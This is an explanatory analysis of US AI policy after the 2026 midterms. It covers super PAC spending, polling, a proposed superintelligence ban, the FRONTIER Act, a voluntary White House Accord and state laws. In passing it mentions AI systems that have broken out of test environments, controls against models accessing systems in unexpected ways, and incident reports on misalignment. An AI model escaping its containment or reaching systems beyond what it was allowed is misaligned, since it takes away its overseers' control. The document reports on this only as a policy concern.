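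Bannon and Sanders have conflicting China policies. A joint pause with China would depend on mutual inspections and probably on giving Beijing better access to chips, and Bannon would offer neither. A US-only slowdown with tighter chip controls would suit him better, and it would carry less risk of losing the lead than a slowdown alone. Sanders might accept the slowdown, but he has emphasized cooperation with China far more, comparing it to Ronald Reagan's nuclear talks with the Soviet Union.

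Both men also needed Trump's support. The day before they spoke, Trump had posted that the idea of AI taking over the world was a "HOAX" and that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. He would have to change his mind to agree to a treaty with Xi or issue an executive order.

People who agree that something is dangerous but not on how to address it can still block a bill they all dislike. Many Democrats and Republicans who favour states' rights already oppose broad bans on state AI laws, according to WYSO. They would find it much harder to write a bill together.

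### Who wants mandatory standards?

The House sponsors of federal standards, led by Trahan and Obernolte, come from both parties, and so do their allies in the states. House Democratic leader Hakeem Jeffries called in September for Congress to act immediately to slow things down and protect people, but he did not endorse a specific law. Roll Call reported that Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee that deals with China, wanted an agreement with Beijing on "basic inspections and safety standards".

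Doug Fiefia of Utah is among the Republicans who support standards despite White House opposition. He sold technology for Google and the software company Workday before entering politics, and he leads a national task force of state lawmakers with Monique Priestley, a Vermont Democrat. In June 2026 he was among the lawmakers who warned Congress that tech companies would use a federal freeze on state AI laws to attack state protections in court. A week later he beat a sitting state senator in the Republican primary by 69.5% to 30.5%, Broadband Breakfast reports. Utah voters may have chosen him for reasons unrelated to AI, but the White House's letter against his bill evidently didn't prevent his win.

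Senator Cynthia Lummis of Wyoming, another Republican, told Semafor in December 2025 that she wanted a national minimum standard that states could exceed. Trahan proposed something similar eleven months later.

Anthropic and OpenAI have commercial as well as safety reasons to want federal standards. A company that already pays for testing and security loses less to careless rivals if the law makes those rivals pay too. A big company can spread the cost of audits over billions of dollars in revenue. A serious accident at any frontier company could also bring harsh rules for all of them, so each gains from better safety at the others. These motives give the companies a reason to prefer standards they already meet, though commercial motives don't make the rules bad.

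Anthropic gave half of the $80 million that Public First Action, a nonprofit that campaigns for stronger safeguards, had raised by the summer, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. Amodei gave $1 million of his own to the related super PAC, a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it doesn't coordinate with candidates. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reports that Anthropic has forbidden the nonprofit to spend the company's money on elections. This condition probably matters less than it appears to, because Anthropic's money can pay for the nonprofit's other work and leave more of the other donors' money for elections.

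OpenAI has proposed federal standards, but its president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna gave $25 million to Leading the Future, the main network of super PACs supporting lighter rules. Brockman planned to give another $25 million but decided against it after many OpenAI employees objected, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. Employees of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI together gave more than $2 million to an opposing super PAC, Public First, Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms* (2026) reported.

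### Who wants lighter rules, or none?

In March 2026, the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard" that would override state laws. Its main reason is the race with China. Speaker Mike Johnson says he supports guardrails but thinks AI companies should police their own safety.

Other Republicans would loosen existing rules. In September 2025 Senator Ted Cruz introduced the SANDBOX Act, which would let AI companies apply for two-year exemptions from federal regulations and renew them for up to eight more years. Transformer's *What Ted Cruz’s SANDBOX Act would actually do* points out that the bill would hardly affect frontier developers, because few federal rules apply to them, and would matter more to companies using AI in health care or finance.

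Trade groups mostly want Congress to replace state laws with a single national standard. The Computer & Communications Industry Association fought a broad AI bill in Connecticut and asked the governor to veto it, but he signed it. Trahan's office published praise for the FRONTIER Act from nine organisations, and Broadband Breakfast notes that the association wasn't among them. Adam Kovacevich, who runs the centre-left industry group Chamber of Progress, complained in June that Democratic states were setting national policy by default and that few people in Washington were working on a federal alternative.

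Libertarians object on principle to national bans. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* accepts that a town may reject a data centre, but argues that a national ban would hold back innovation and let the federal government interfere in local decisions about land.

Investors have the most direct financial stake. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz run the venture capital firm a16z, which has put billions of dollars into AI start-ups, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Each gave $25 million to the super PAC network Leading the Future. The network says it wants a "smart national regulatory framework", and its affiliated nonprofit, Build American AI, has urged Congress to adopt the White House plan, as Common Dreams' *Watchdog's Online Tracker* reports. Build American AI's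 director, Nathan Leamer, argues that start-ups can't navigate about 1,200 state proposals and laws. Most proposals never become law, so the actual burden is much smaller.

Leading the Future also supported Obernolte in his primary and praised him as a proven legislative champion, according to Fox News' *Trump-backed candidates score major boost from deep-pocketed AI Super PAC*. He is a sponsor of the main House bill for mandatory standards, so the investors don't reject every federal duty. They may well accept audits for the largest companies if Congress blocks state rules in exchange. Trahan's floor would take away most of their gain from that trade.

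### What did the rival campaigns spend?

Leading the Future started in August 2025 with about $100 million. It copied the strategy of the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC spent tens of millions of dollars in 2024 opposing candidates who criticized the industry and supporting those who were friendly to it. Public First formed a few months later to oppose Leading the Future. Both networks have one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

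The published totals for the 2026 elections differ a good deal:

| Who counted | For stricter rules | For lighter rules |
|---|---|---|
| Gage, from federal election records up to 6 November | $44.4 million | $27.9 million |
| NDTV Profit, from a Bloomberg report | More than $63 million, by Public First's own count | At least $54 million, by Leading the Future |

*The AI Factions* (Gage, 2026) counts only what AI-focused groups reported to the federal election regulator as independent spending for or against candidates. Bloomberg's larger totals probably include other costs and spending on state races, such as the $2 million that Leading the Future spent on the Florida governor's race. By either count, the groups that wanted stricter rules spent more. This fits poorly with the common picture of a rich industry buying off a poorly funded safety movement, though much of the safety money also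 came from the industry.

Neither side was among the biggest spenders of the year. Elon Musk spent more than $445 million on the elections, and the crypto industry's Fairshake spent $166 million. Meta concentrated on the states, where it planned to spend $65 million through its own committees.

The most expensive contest was a Democratic congressional primary in New York City in June. Pro-safety groups spent $19 million to support Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's RAISE Act, and Leading the Future spent $8 million against him, according to Fortune (2026). Together, those sums equal more than a third of the total in Gage's count. Bores lost to Micah Lasher, who then promised to pursue the same AI regulation.

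Both networks became much more careful afterwards. Sledge found that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to close general-election races by late October. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election, mostly in safe seats.

### How did their candidates do?

Leading the Future had a higher win rate than Public First. Of the 48 congressional candidates it backed, 41 won, and two races were undecided when Bloomberg counted. Public First backed 17, and 10 won. But a group can raise its win rate by funding candidates who were going to win anyway. *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways* (White, 2026) describes how tech super PACs do this to reward loyalty and improve their statistics.

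Close races are better evidence of whether the money changed votes. In South Carolina, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent between $4.1 million and $4.8 million, depending on the count, on the Republican senator Darline Graham. She lost to Annie Andrews, who had nicknamed her "Data Center Darline" (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). Alliance for a Better Future, a conservative AI group, spent about $2 million on four Republican Senate candidates in Michigan, Maine, Iowa and Kansas, and all four lost.

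Public First helped elect Manny Rutinel in Colorado and Scott Wiener in California, who wrote two of the most sweeping state AI laws. In Rutinel's race it spent $600,000 against the Republican incumbent, and a separate super PAC spent $977,000 on Rutinel's primary. Some of Public First's other spending failed, including $960,000 for an Alabama Republican who won his primary and then lost the seat. Two newer groups that campaign for stronger rules, Tomorrow Together and Guardrails Alliance, together opposed 11 candidates, all of whom lost. Two Democratic operatives founded Guardrails Alliance in June with backing from union members and AI safety researchers, according to Arizona Capitol Times (2026).

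That perfect score is less impressive than it looks, because Democrats did extremely well across the country. Hashim (2026) concludes in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that AI doesn't seem to have decided votes outside some local races. In the closest races, most Republicans whom either AI camp supported lost, including those whom safety groups liked. The elections therefore can't show that campaigning for AI safety wins seats. But a Republican senator lost in a state Trump had won by 18 points, despite several million dollars in support from AI investors, and other candidates will have noticed.

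Campaign money doesn't reliably buy a politician's vote on AI. The Leading the Future network backed Byron Donalds with $2 million, and he then won the governorship of Florida and came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose. Ben McAdams of Utah, one of the network's main beneficiaries in the House, has called for federal guardrails.

Altman said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working. Ron Conway, the only named Democratic donor to Leading the Future, said that month that he wouldn't give again. The network still had just over $20 million left after the elections. It only needs to stop or weaken a bill at one stage, while supporters of regulation have to get the bill through both chambers and past the president.

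The safety side also won without asking voters to endorse a pause. Its campaigns turned fear of extinction into messages about jobs, children and data centres, according to ynet's *תבוסה לענקיות ה-AI* (2026), an Israeli article based on reporting by Politico. Public First wants stronger safeguards, and its best-known winners wrote state standards. Pause supporters can fairly claim that voters are uneasy about AI, but not that these victories were votes for a pause.

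### Does a pause campaign help standards or hurt them?

Sociologists call the influence of a movement's radicals on its moderates a radical flank effect. It can be positive, if the radicals make the moderates look reasonable or frighten opponents into dealing with the moderates, or negative, if the public blames the whole movement for what the radicals want or the two wings fight each other.

The classic evidence comes from the American civil rights movement. In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), Herbert Haines compared the income of moderate and radical Black organisations from 1957 to 1970. He found that white donors gave more to the moderate groups, especially in the late 1960s, when militancy and unrest were growing, though many people had expected militancy to scare donors off.

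*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports experiments that separate radical groups' goals from their tactics. Participants read about animal rights or climate groups. They supported a moderate group more when it appeared alongside one that used radical tactics, such as damaging property, because the moderate group seemed less extreme by comparison. A radical agenda pursued with ordinary tactics didn't have this effect.

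A real protest gave a similar result. In November 2022 the British group Just Stop Oil disrupted the motorway around London for several days. Ostarek, Simpson and colleagues surveyed the same people before and after for *Radical climate protests linked to increases in public support for moderate organizations* (2024). Those who became more aware of Just Stop Oil also tended to become more supportive of Friends of the Earth, a moderate group. The radicals themselves may lose support, however, since *The activist's dilemma* (Feinberg, Willer and Kovacheff, 2020) found that extreme protest tactics reduced support for the movements that used them.

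These findings apply only partly to AI. Pause campaigners make a radical demand but mostly pursue it through bills, open letters and conferences. Judging by the experiments, this approach should do little to make moderate groups more popular.

A closer comparison is the campaign that Bill McKibben and his group 350.org ran to get American universities to sell their shares in fossil fuel companies. The campaign made a radical demand through mostly conventional methods. Schifeling and Hoffman (2019), in *Bill McKibben's Influence on U.S. Climate Change Discourse*, analysed news coverage and found that divestment itself made limited progress, while milder ideas such as a carbon tax gained attention and legitimacy. A pause campaign could similarly bring attention and legitimacy to audits and licensing. However, the study measured public debate and couldn't prove that the campaign caused the change.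 Even with the added legitimacy, a carbon tax has not become national law in the United States.

The AI debate shows some signs of a positive effect. When Sanders and Casar presented their bill, Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI, a safety group, praised them for taking superintelligence seriously and then called for "a more measured approach" than their ban. Amodei likewise presents his plan as an alternative to a pause. His proposals have become much stricter since 2025, but AI has also advanced and broken out of test environments in that time, so nobody can tell how much the pause campaign contributed.

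Opponents can also use the pause to argue against standards. When lawmakers were pressing Speaker Johnson for safeguards in September, he rejected a moratorium. Most of the standards proposed in Congress would let development continue, so many of those lawmakers hadn't asked for the policy he rejected. In Kansas, an advertisement from Alliance for a Better Future warned that politicians like Sanders and Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would regulate AI for their own benefit. The Republican it supported lost, though probably for other reasons. Supporters of standards are more vulnerable to this tactic in Republican districts, where they need votes and Sanders is unpopular.

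The danger of a split depends on how pause supporters vote on a weaker bill. Suppose a legislature has 100 members, of whom 15 want a pause, 40 want standards and 45 want neither. Standards pass by 55 to 45 if the pause supporters accept them as a first step. If those 15 abstain, standards fail by 45 to 40, unless pressure for a pause has persuaded at least three of the 45 opponents to settle for standards. If the 15 vote against the bill, it passes only if at least 11 of the 45 switch sides.

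Sanders and Casar would have little reason to oppose a strong licensing bill, because their own bill ends its pause with a licensing system. A federal disclosure law that overrode state rules would be a harder choice for them. Casar answered Amodei's November essay by writing, "Blog posts are nice. Laws are better," according to Common Dreams. But he and his allies could reasonably decide that a weak federal law was worse than none if it stopped California and New York from passing stronger ones.

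## What do voters want, and what could Congress pass?

In a September 2026 poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC, 64% of American adults said AI is developing too fast, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026). About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. Slightly fewer than half said the same about competing with China.

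Axios' *Exclusive poll* (2023) reports that 72% of voters in a July 2023 survey already wanted slower AI development. Congress has still not passed a law to slow it.

### How much does the wording matter?

Some of the groups that pay for polls on AI also campaign on it. The Artificial Intelligence Policy Institute, the think tank behind the 2023 survey, favours a cautious approach. The Future of Life Institute (2025), which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, asked about both a pause and regulation. Question wording also varies among pollsters that don't campaign on AI. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) includes people who answered "not sure". A Harris poll for Axios, described in AURN News' *Most Americans Say AI Is Advancing Too Quickly* (2025), used wording close to a slogan. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* separates people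 who want to slow AI from those who want to stop it.

| What people responded to | Who asked, when and whom | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Whether AI is developing too fast, too slowly or about right | AP-NORC, September 2026, US adults | 64% too fast, 27% about right, 8% too slow |
| The same choice, plus "not sure" | Pew Research Center, 17–23 February 2026, US adults | 63% too quickly, 19% about right, 2% too slowly, 16% not sure |
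| "Take AI creation slowly and get it right the first time" | Axios Harris, May 2025, 2,123 adults | 77% in favour |
| Slowing AI down or speeding it up | YouGov for the AI Policy Institute, 18–21 July 2023, 1,001 voters | 72% slow down, 8% speed up |
| Slow, heavily regulated development | Future of Life Institute, published October 2025, US adults | Nearly three-quarters in favour |
| An immediate pause until safety is proven | The same survey | Just under two-thirds in favour |
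| Slowing AI or stopping it completely | CBS News and YouGov, 16–18 September 2026, 2,051 adults | Most want it slower; very few want it stopped |

Almost the same share of respondents said AI was moving too fast in the Pew poll as in the AP-NORC poll, even though Pew let people say they weren't sure and one in six did.

Support for a pause depends much more on how the question is asked. The Future of Life Institute's two results add up to well over 100%, so at least a third of adults must have supported both a pause and slow, regulated development, evidently without seeing them as conflicting. The condition "until safety is proven" also makes a pause easier to support, because few people want to argue for AI that hasn't been proven safe. When CBS News gave people the option of slowing AI down, hardly anyone wanted to stop it. Campaigners can therefore truthfully claim that most Americans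 support a pause, and their opponents that very few want to stop AI.

Voters who want more regulation haven't necessarily chosen a policy. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) cites an October survey in which 66% of registered voters wanted more AI regulation. Those voters could support a yearly audit, a licensing agency or a 10²⁵ FLOP limit on training, and might change their minds after hearing the drawbacks of each.

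Republican voters' views matter most for a bill that needs Republican votes, and polls of those voters have produced different results. In a survey that ended on 1 June, YouGov (2026) found that 66% of Republicans thought AI was advancing too quickly. In the AP-NORC poll, only about half thought so. Trump's attacks on AI safety warnings in September may have changed some minds, but the pollsters also asked different questions and used different samples.

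### Did people vote on AI?

In an NBC News exit poll, 23% of voters called data centres, or possibly AI and data centres together, "crucial" to their vote for Congress, and another 33% called the issue a "major" factor. The topic is unclear because Lau and colleagues describe the question as covering both, while Nazzaro and Frazin, in *Voters fiercely reject data centers*, mention only data centres. Someone worried about electricity bills could give the same answer as someone worried about losing control of AI. In the same poll, 76% opposed a new data centre in their community.

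Strong opinions about data centres didn't stop most people from voting for their usual party. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data centre in their area but still voted mainly for Republican candidates. Democrats can't assume worried voters trust them, since about four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI.

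Congress has already responded to the complaint about electricity. On 9 November the Senate voted 73 to 25 to advance a bill that would, among other things, protect households from data centres' energy costs, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). No frontier AI safety bill has come close to that margin.

### How many votes would a bill need?

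Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 House seats and 56 of the 100 Senate seats, according to The Korea Times' *Democrats clinch historic House majority of at least 259 seats* (2026). The Senate figure includes Sanders, an independent who sits with them. Republicans have at least 173 House seats. Three House seats were still open on 2 December, according to Skinner's *Democrats may still win 3 more House seats* (2026), so Democrats will finish with between 259 and 262. In the Minnesota race, the Democrat led by 324 votes before a recount, and the state expects to certify the result on 8 December. The other two seats are in Louisiana, which holds runoffs on 12 December.

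The new Congress meets on 3 January 2027. Every bill that the old one hasn't passed expires then, so sponsors of both the pause and the standards will have to reintroduce their bills. The table assumes that every member votes.

| Step | Votes needed | Republicans needed if all Democrats vote yes |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 4 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 31, or 28 if Democrats win all three open seats |
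| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 11 |

Democrats could lose the votes of 41 of their House members and still pass a bill. A Senate majority could abolish the 60-vote rule, but a president could still veto the bill. Overriding a veto would take the votes of a quarter of Republican senators and more than one in six House Republicans.

### Would Trump sign an AI safety law?

Before the elections, Trump promised to become "Mr. Veto" if Republicans lost their majority (Giella, *What Trump has said about AI kill switch as Democrats take Congress*, 2026). In September he dismissed the need for new AI rules, claiming that the government already has "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (Roll Call, *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). He also says regulation could make the country lose its lead over China.

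Trump's position has some flexibility. He spoke in November of "moderate regulations", and in March the White House asked Congress for a national law that would override state rules but also protect children and hold down electricity costs. Owen Daniels of Georgetown University said in the Associated Press article *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) that Democrats might do well to align their proposals with that request. Sanders thinks Trump is persuadable because "he changes his mind every day", as he says in McQue's *Regulating AI will be a top priority for congressional Democrats* (2026). A bill could also become law without Trump's signature if Congress is in session and he doesn't veto it within ten days, not counting Sundays.

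A serious accident could quickly change the odds of passage. Ed Mills, a policy analyst at the investment bank Raymond James, said in AsiaOne's *Democrats planning flood of AI bills when they take control of Congress* (2026) that a crisis might build enough support to overcome presidential opposition. The Hugging Face break-in alarmed members of both parties but didn't build that much support.

### Could the Sanders–Casar bill pass?

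The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act has very little chance in the new Congress. Without Republican votes, the bill would need 84% of House Democrats to pass the House. If 100 Democrats voted no, it would need 59 Republicans. In the Senate, ending debate would take every Democrat and four Republicans. If Trump vetoed the bill, overriding him would take every Democratic senator and 11 Republican senators.

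The bill does have new allies. Abdul El-Sayed, who won a Senate seat in Michigan, wants to ban superintelligence and recursive self-improvement. William Lawrence, who won a House seat there, called for a pause during his campaign. Ro Khanna, who co-sponsored the Sanders–Casar bill, reportedly plans his own bill to ban models capable of recursive self-improvement until federal safeguards are in place. It would be narrower than a pause on all advanced AI and might attract more Democrats, but Trump could veto it too.

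A new group called Irreplaceable began a campaign in early December to halt all frontier AI development. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws, though Congress would have to pass the pause first. The group's model is the nuclear freeze campaign of the 1980s. Most of the states that voted on a freeze in 1982 supported it, and the House passed a non-binding resolution in 1983, but the Senate rejected the idea and the United States never froze its arsenal. The campaign may still have helped to push the government towards arms control.

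### Could the FRONTIER Act pass?

The FRONTIER Act starts from a much better position. It had 11 co-sponsors from both parties by mid-November, and Democrats could pass it in the House without Republican votes. In the Senate, they would need only four Republicans to end debate.

Josh Hawley of Missouri and John Kennedy of Louisiana are two obvious Republicans for Democrats to ask. Hawley has a bill with the Democrat Richard Blumenthal that would have the Energy Department test advanced AI for dangers such as loss of control. Kennedy wrote the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require developers to let people shut their systems down, but the Senate blocked it in September. Supporting tests or an off switch doesn't commit either senator to supporting yearly audits, and even if both agreed, Democrats would need two more Republicans.

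Disagreement over preemption makes this harder. Trahan's revised version would let states keep stricter laws, which suits Democrats, but her Republican co-author hasn't signed on. A version that overrode state laws would probably win more Republicans and lose some Democrats. If ten Democratic senators opposed that version, supporters would need 14 Republicans instead of four. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws if the federal standard is too weak.

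An attempt to override state AI laws without offering safeguards in return has already failed. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on those laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast. The margin exaggerates the opposition, since even Ted Cruz, who had championed the freeze, voted to remove it after a compromise collapsed.

Democrats also disagree about who should write the law. Jeffries, who is likely to become Speaker, declined in October to rule out a special House committee on AI. Semafor later reported that some incoming committee leaders were lobbying against one to protect their own authority. In the Senate, Chris Van Hollen backed a joint committee with the House, but on 1 December his colleagues instead re-elected Chuck Schumer as leader, who hasn't taken a public position on the idea. A new committee could prevent several panels from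 producing conflicting bills, but Congress would spend part of 2027 setting it up, and members will soon turn to the 2028 presidential election.

Democrats can seek information from AI companies without Trump or any Republican votes. In October, while still in the minority, Democratic House committee leaders asked five frontier companies to report misalignment and safety incidents to Congress within 48 hours of detecting them. From January, the party can subpoena documents and testimony. That would give Congress better evidence for a law, but wouldn't let it stop a model.

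### What could Congress attach to the defence bill?

Congress passes a defence bill every year, and members often add measures to it that might not pass on their own. A president who vetoes the bill also blocks military policies he wants. Even so, Trump vetoed one in December 2020, and Congress overrode the veto.

This year's AI additions concern chips. A scandal over suspected Chinese espionage around Nvidia's chief executive led members of both parties to demand tighter controls. Officials had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May 2026, but none had shipped. The updated AI OVERWATCH Act, one of four bills whose language members want to include, would permanently ban sales of the most advanced chips to China and stop Chinese companies from using them remotely. Johnson and Jeffries have both supported adding chip restrictions to the final bill, so these restrictions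 have a better chance of passing than any safety law.

The chip provisions wouldn't require American developers to test anything or slow down. At most, they could make a later slowdown less risky by protecting the American lead. The next defence bill, in late 2027, could require audits or incident reporting if supporters had the votes to add them.

### What does the White House Accord require?

The administration's own approach is a voluntary accord, which Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed in September 2026. Officials met with the companies on 3 December to set dates, according to CNA (2026).

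| Deadline | What the companies agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor, and announce a process for controls that keep models from accessing systems in unexpected ways |
| 31 January 2027 | Have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to hold a first meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance |

These dates are much earlier than any new statute could take effect. Even if Congress passed the July version of the FRONTIER Act in mid-2027, its requirement to hire auditors would start 18 months after the accord's deadline.

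But a company that hires an auditor may not complete an audit, and the accord lets companies choose their own auditors and write their own standards. A company that misses a deadline faces embarrassment but no fine. The accord could still help a later law, because a company that already pays for an auditor has less to lose from being legally required to have one. Thom Tillis, a retiring Republican senator, suggested in September that Congress could turn some industry rules into law. Opponents could also use the accord to argue that no law is needed.

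### What can states do in the meantime?

States can pass AI laws without 60 votes in the Senate or the president's signature. Democrats took six governorships from Republicans, for a total of 30, and won full control of six more state governments. This gives supporters of strong state rules more states in which to pass them. National Law Review expects existing state laws to keep setting the minimum standard that companies follow in practice.

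Many of the winners ran on data centres more than on frontier models. Democrats who took a hard line on data centres won the governorships of Texas, Ohio and Georgia, according to PBS News' *Opposition to AI data centers in the midterms foreshadows tougher regulations ahead* (2026). Texas governor-elect Gina Hinojosa has vowed to halt their construction, and voters across the country passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict them. Companies can build in another state or abroad instead, so these limits will probably relocate computing power more than reduce it. A state law on safety plans or audits applies to a developer wherever it trains its models, as long as it does business in the state.

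### Is a likely weak law better than an unlikely strong one?

One way to compare the policies is to multiply the chance that each becomes law by how much it would reduce the risk of catastrophe:

expected reduction = chance of adoption × reduction if adopted

To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose mandatory standards have a 20% chance of becoming federal law by the end of 2028 and would cut the risk by a tenth, while a hard pause has a 1% chance and would cut the risk by half.

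| | Chance of adoption | Reduction if adopted | Expected reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mandatory standards | 20% | 10% | 2% |
| Hard pause | 1% | 50% | 0.5% |

Standards come out four times better than the pause. The two would be equal if the pause's chance of passing rose to 4%, or if standards cut the risk by only 2.5%. Someone who agrees with MIRI that no regulator knows how to make superintelligence safe could easily believe that standards would reduce the risk that little.

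A campaigner deciding where to spend money needs to know how much it would change each policy's chance of adoption, which the calculation doesn't show. If a donation could raise either chance by a tenth of a percentage point, it would do five times as much good spent on the pause, because the pause would reduce the risk five times as much once adopted. But raising the chance of a pause by that much might cost far more than doing the same for safety standards.

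The table also shows the two policies separately, although one could affect the other. A standards law could make a later pause easier to enforce, or persuade voters that Congress had dealt with the problem. How much either policy reduces the risk also depends on what else is in force. A federal law that replaced stronger state laws might increase the risk, and so might an American pause that let a careless rival take the lead. The table also leaves out what people would lose by waiting for new medicines and other benefits.

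Timing may matter most. Congress is most likely to pass a pause after an accident frightens enough Republicans into voting to override a veto. A pause would then have far more than a 1% chance of passing, but it might come too late to prevent the worst harm.
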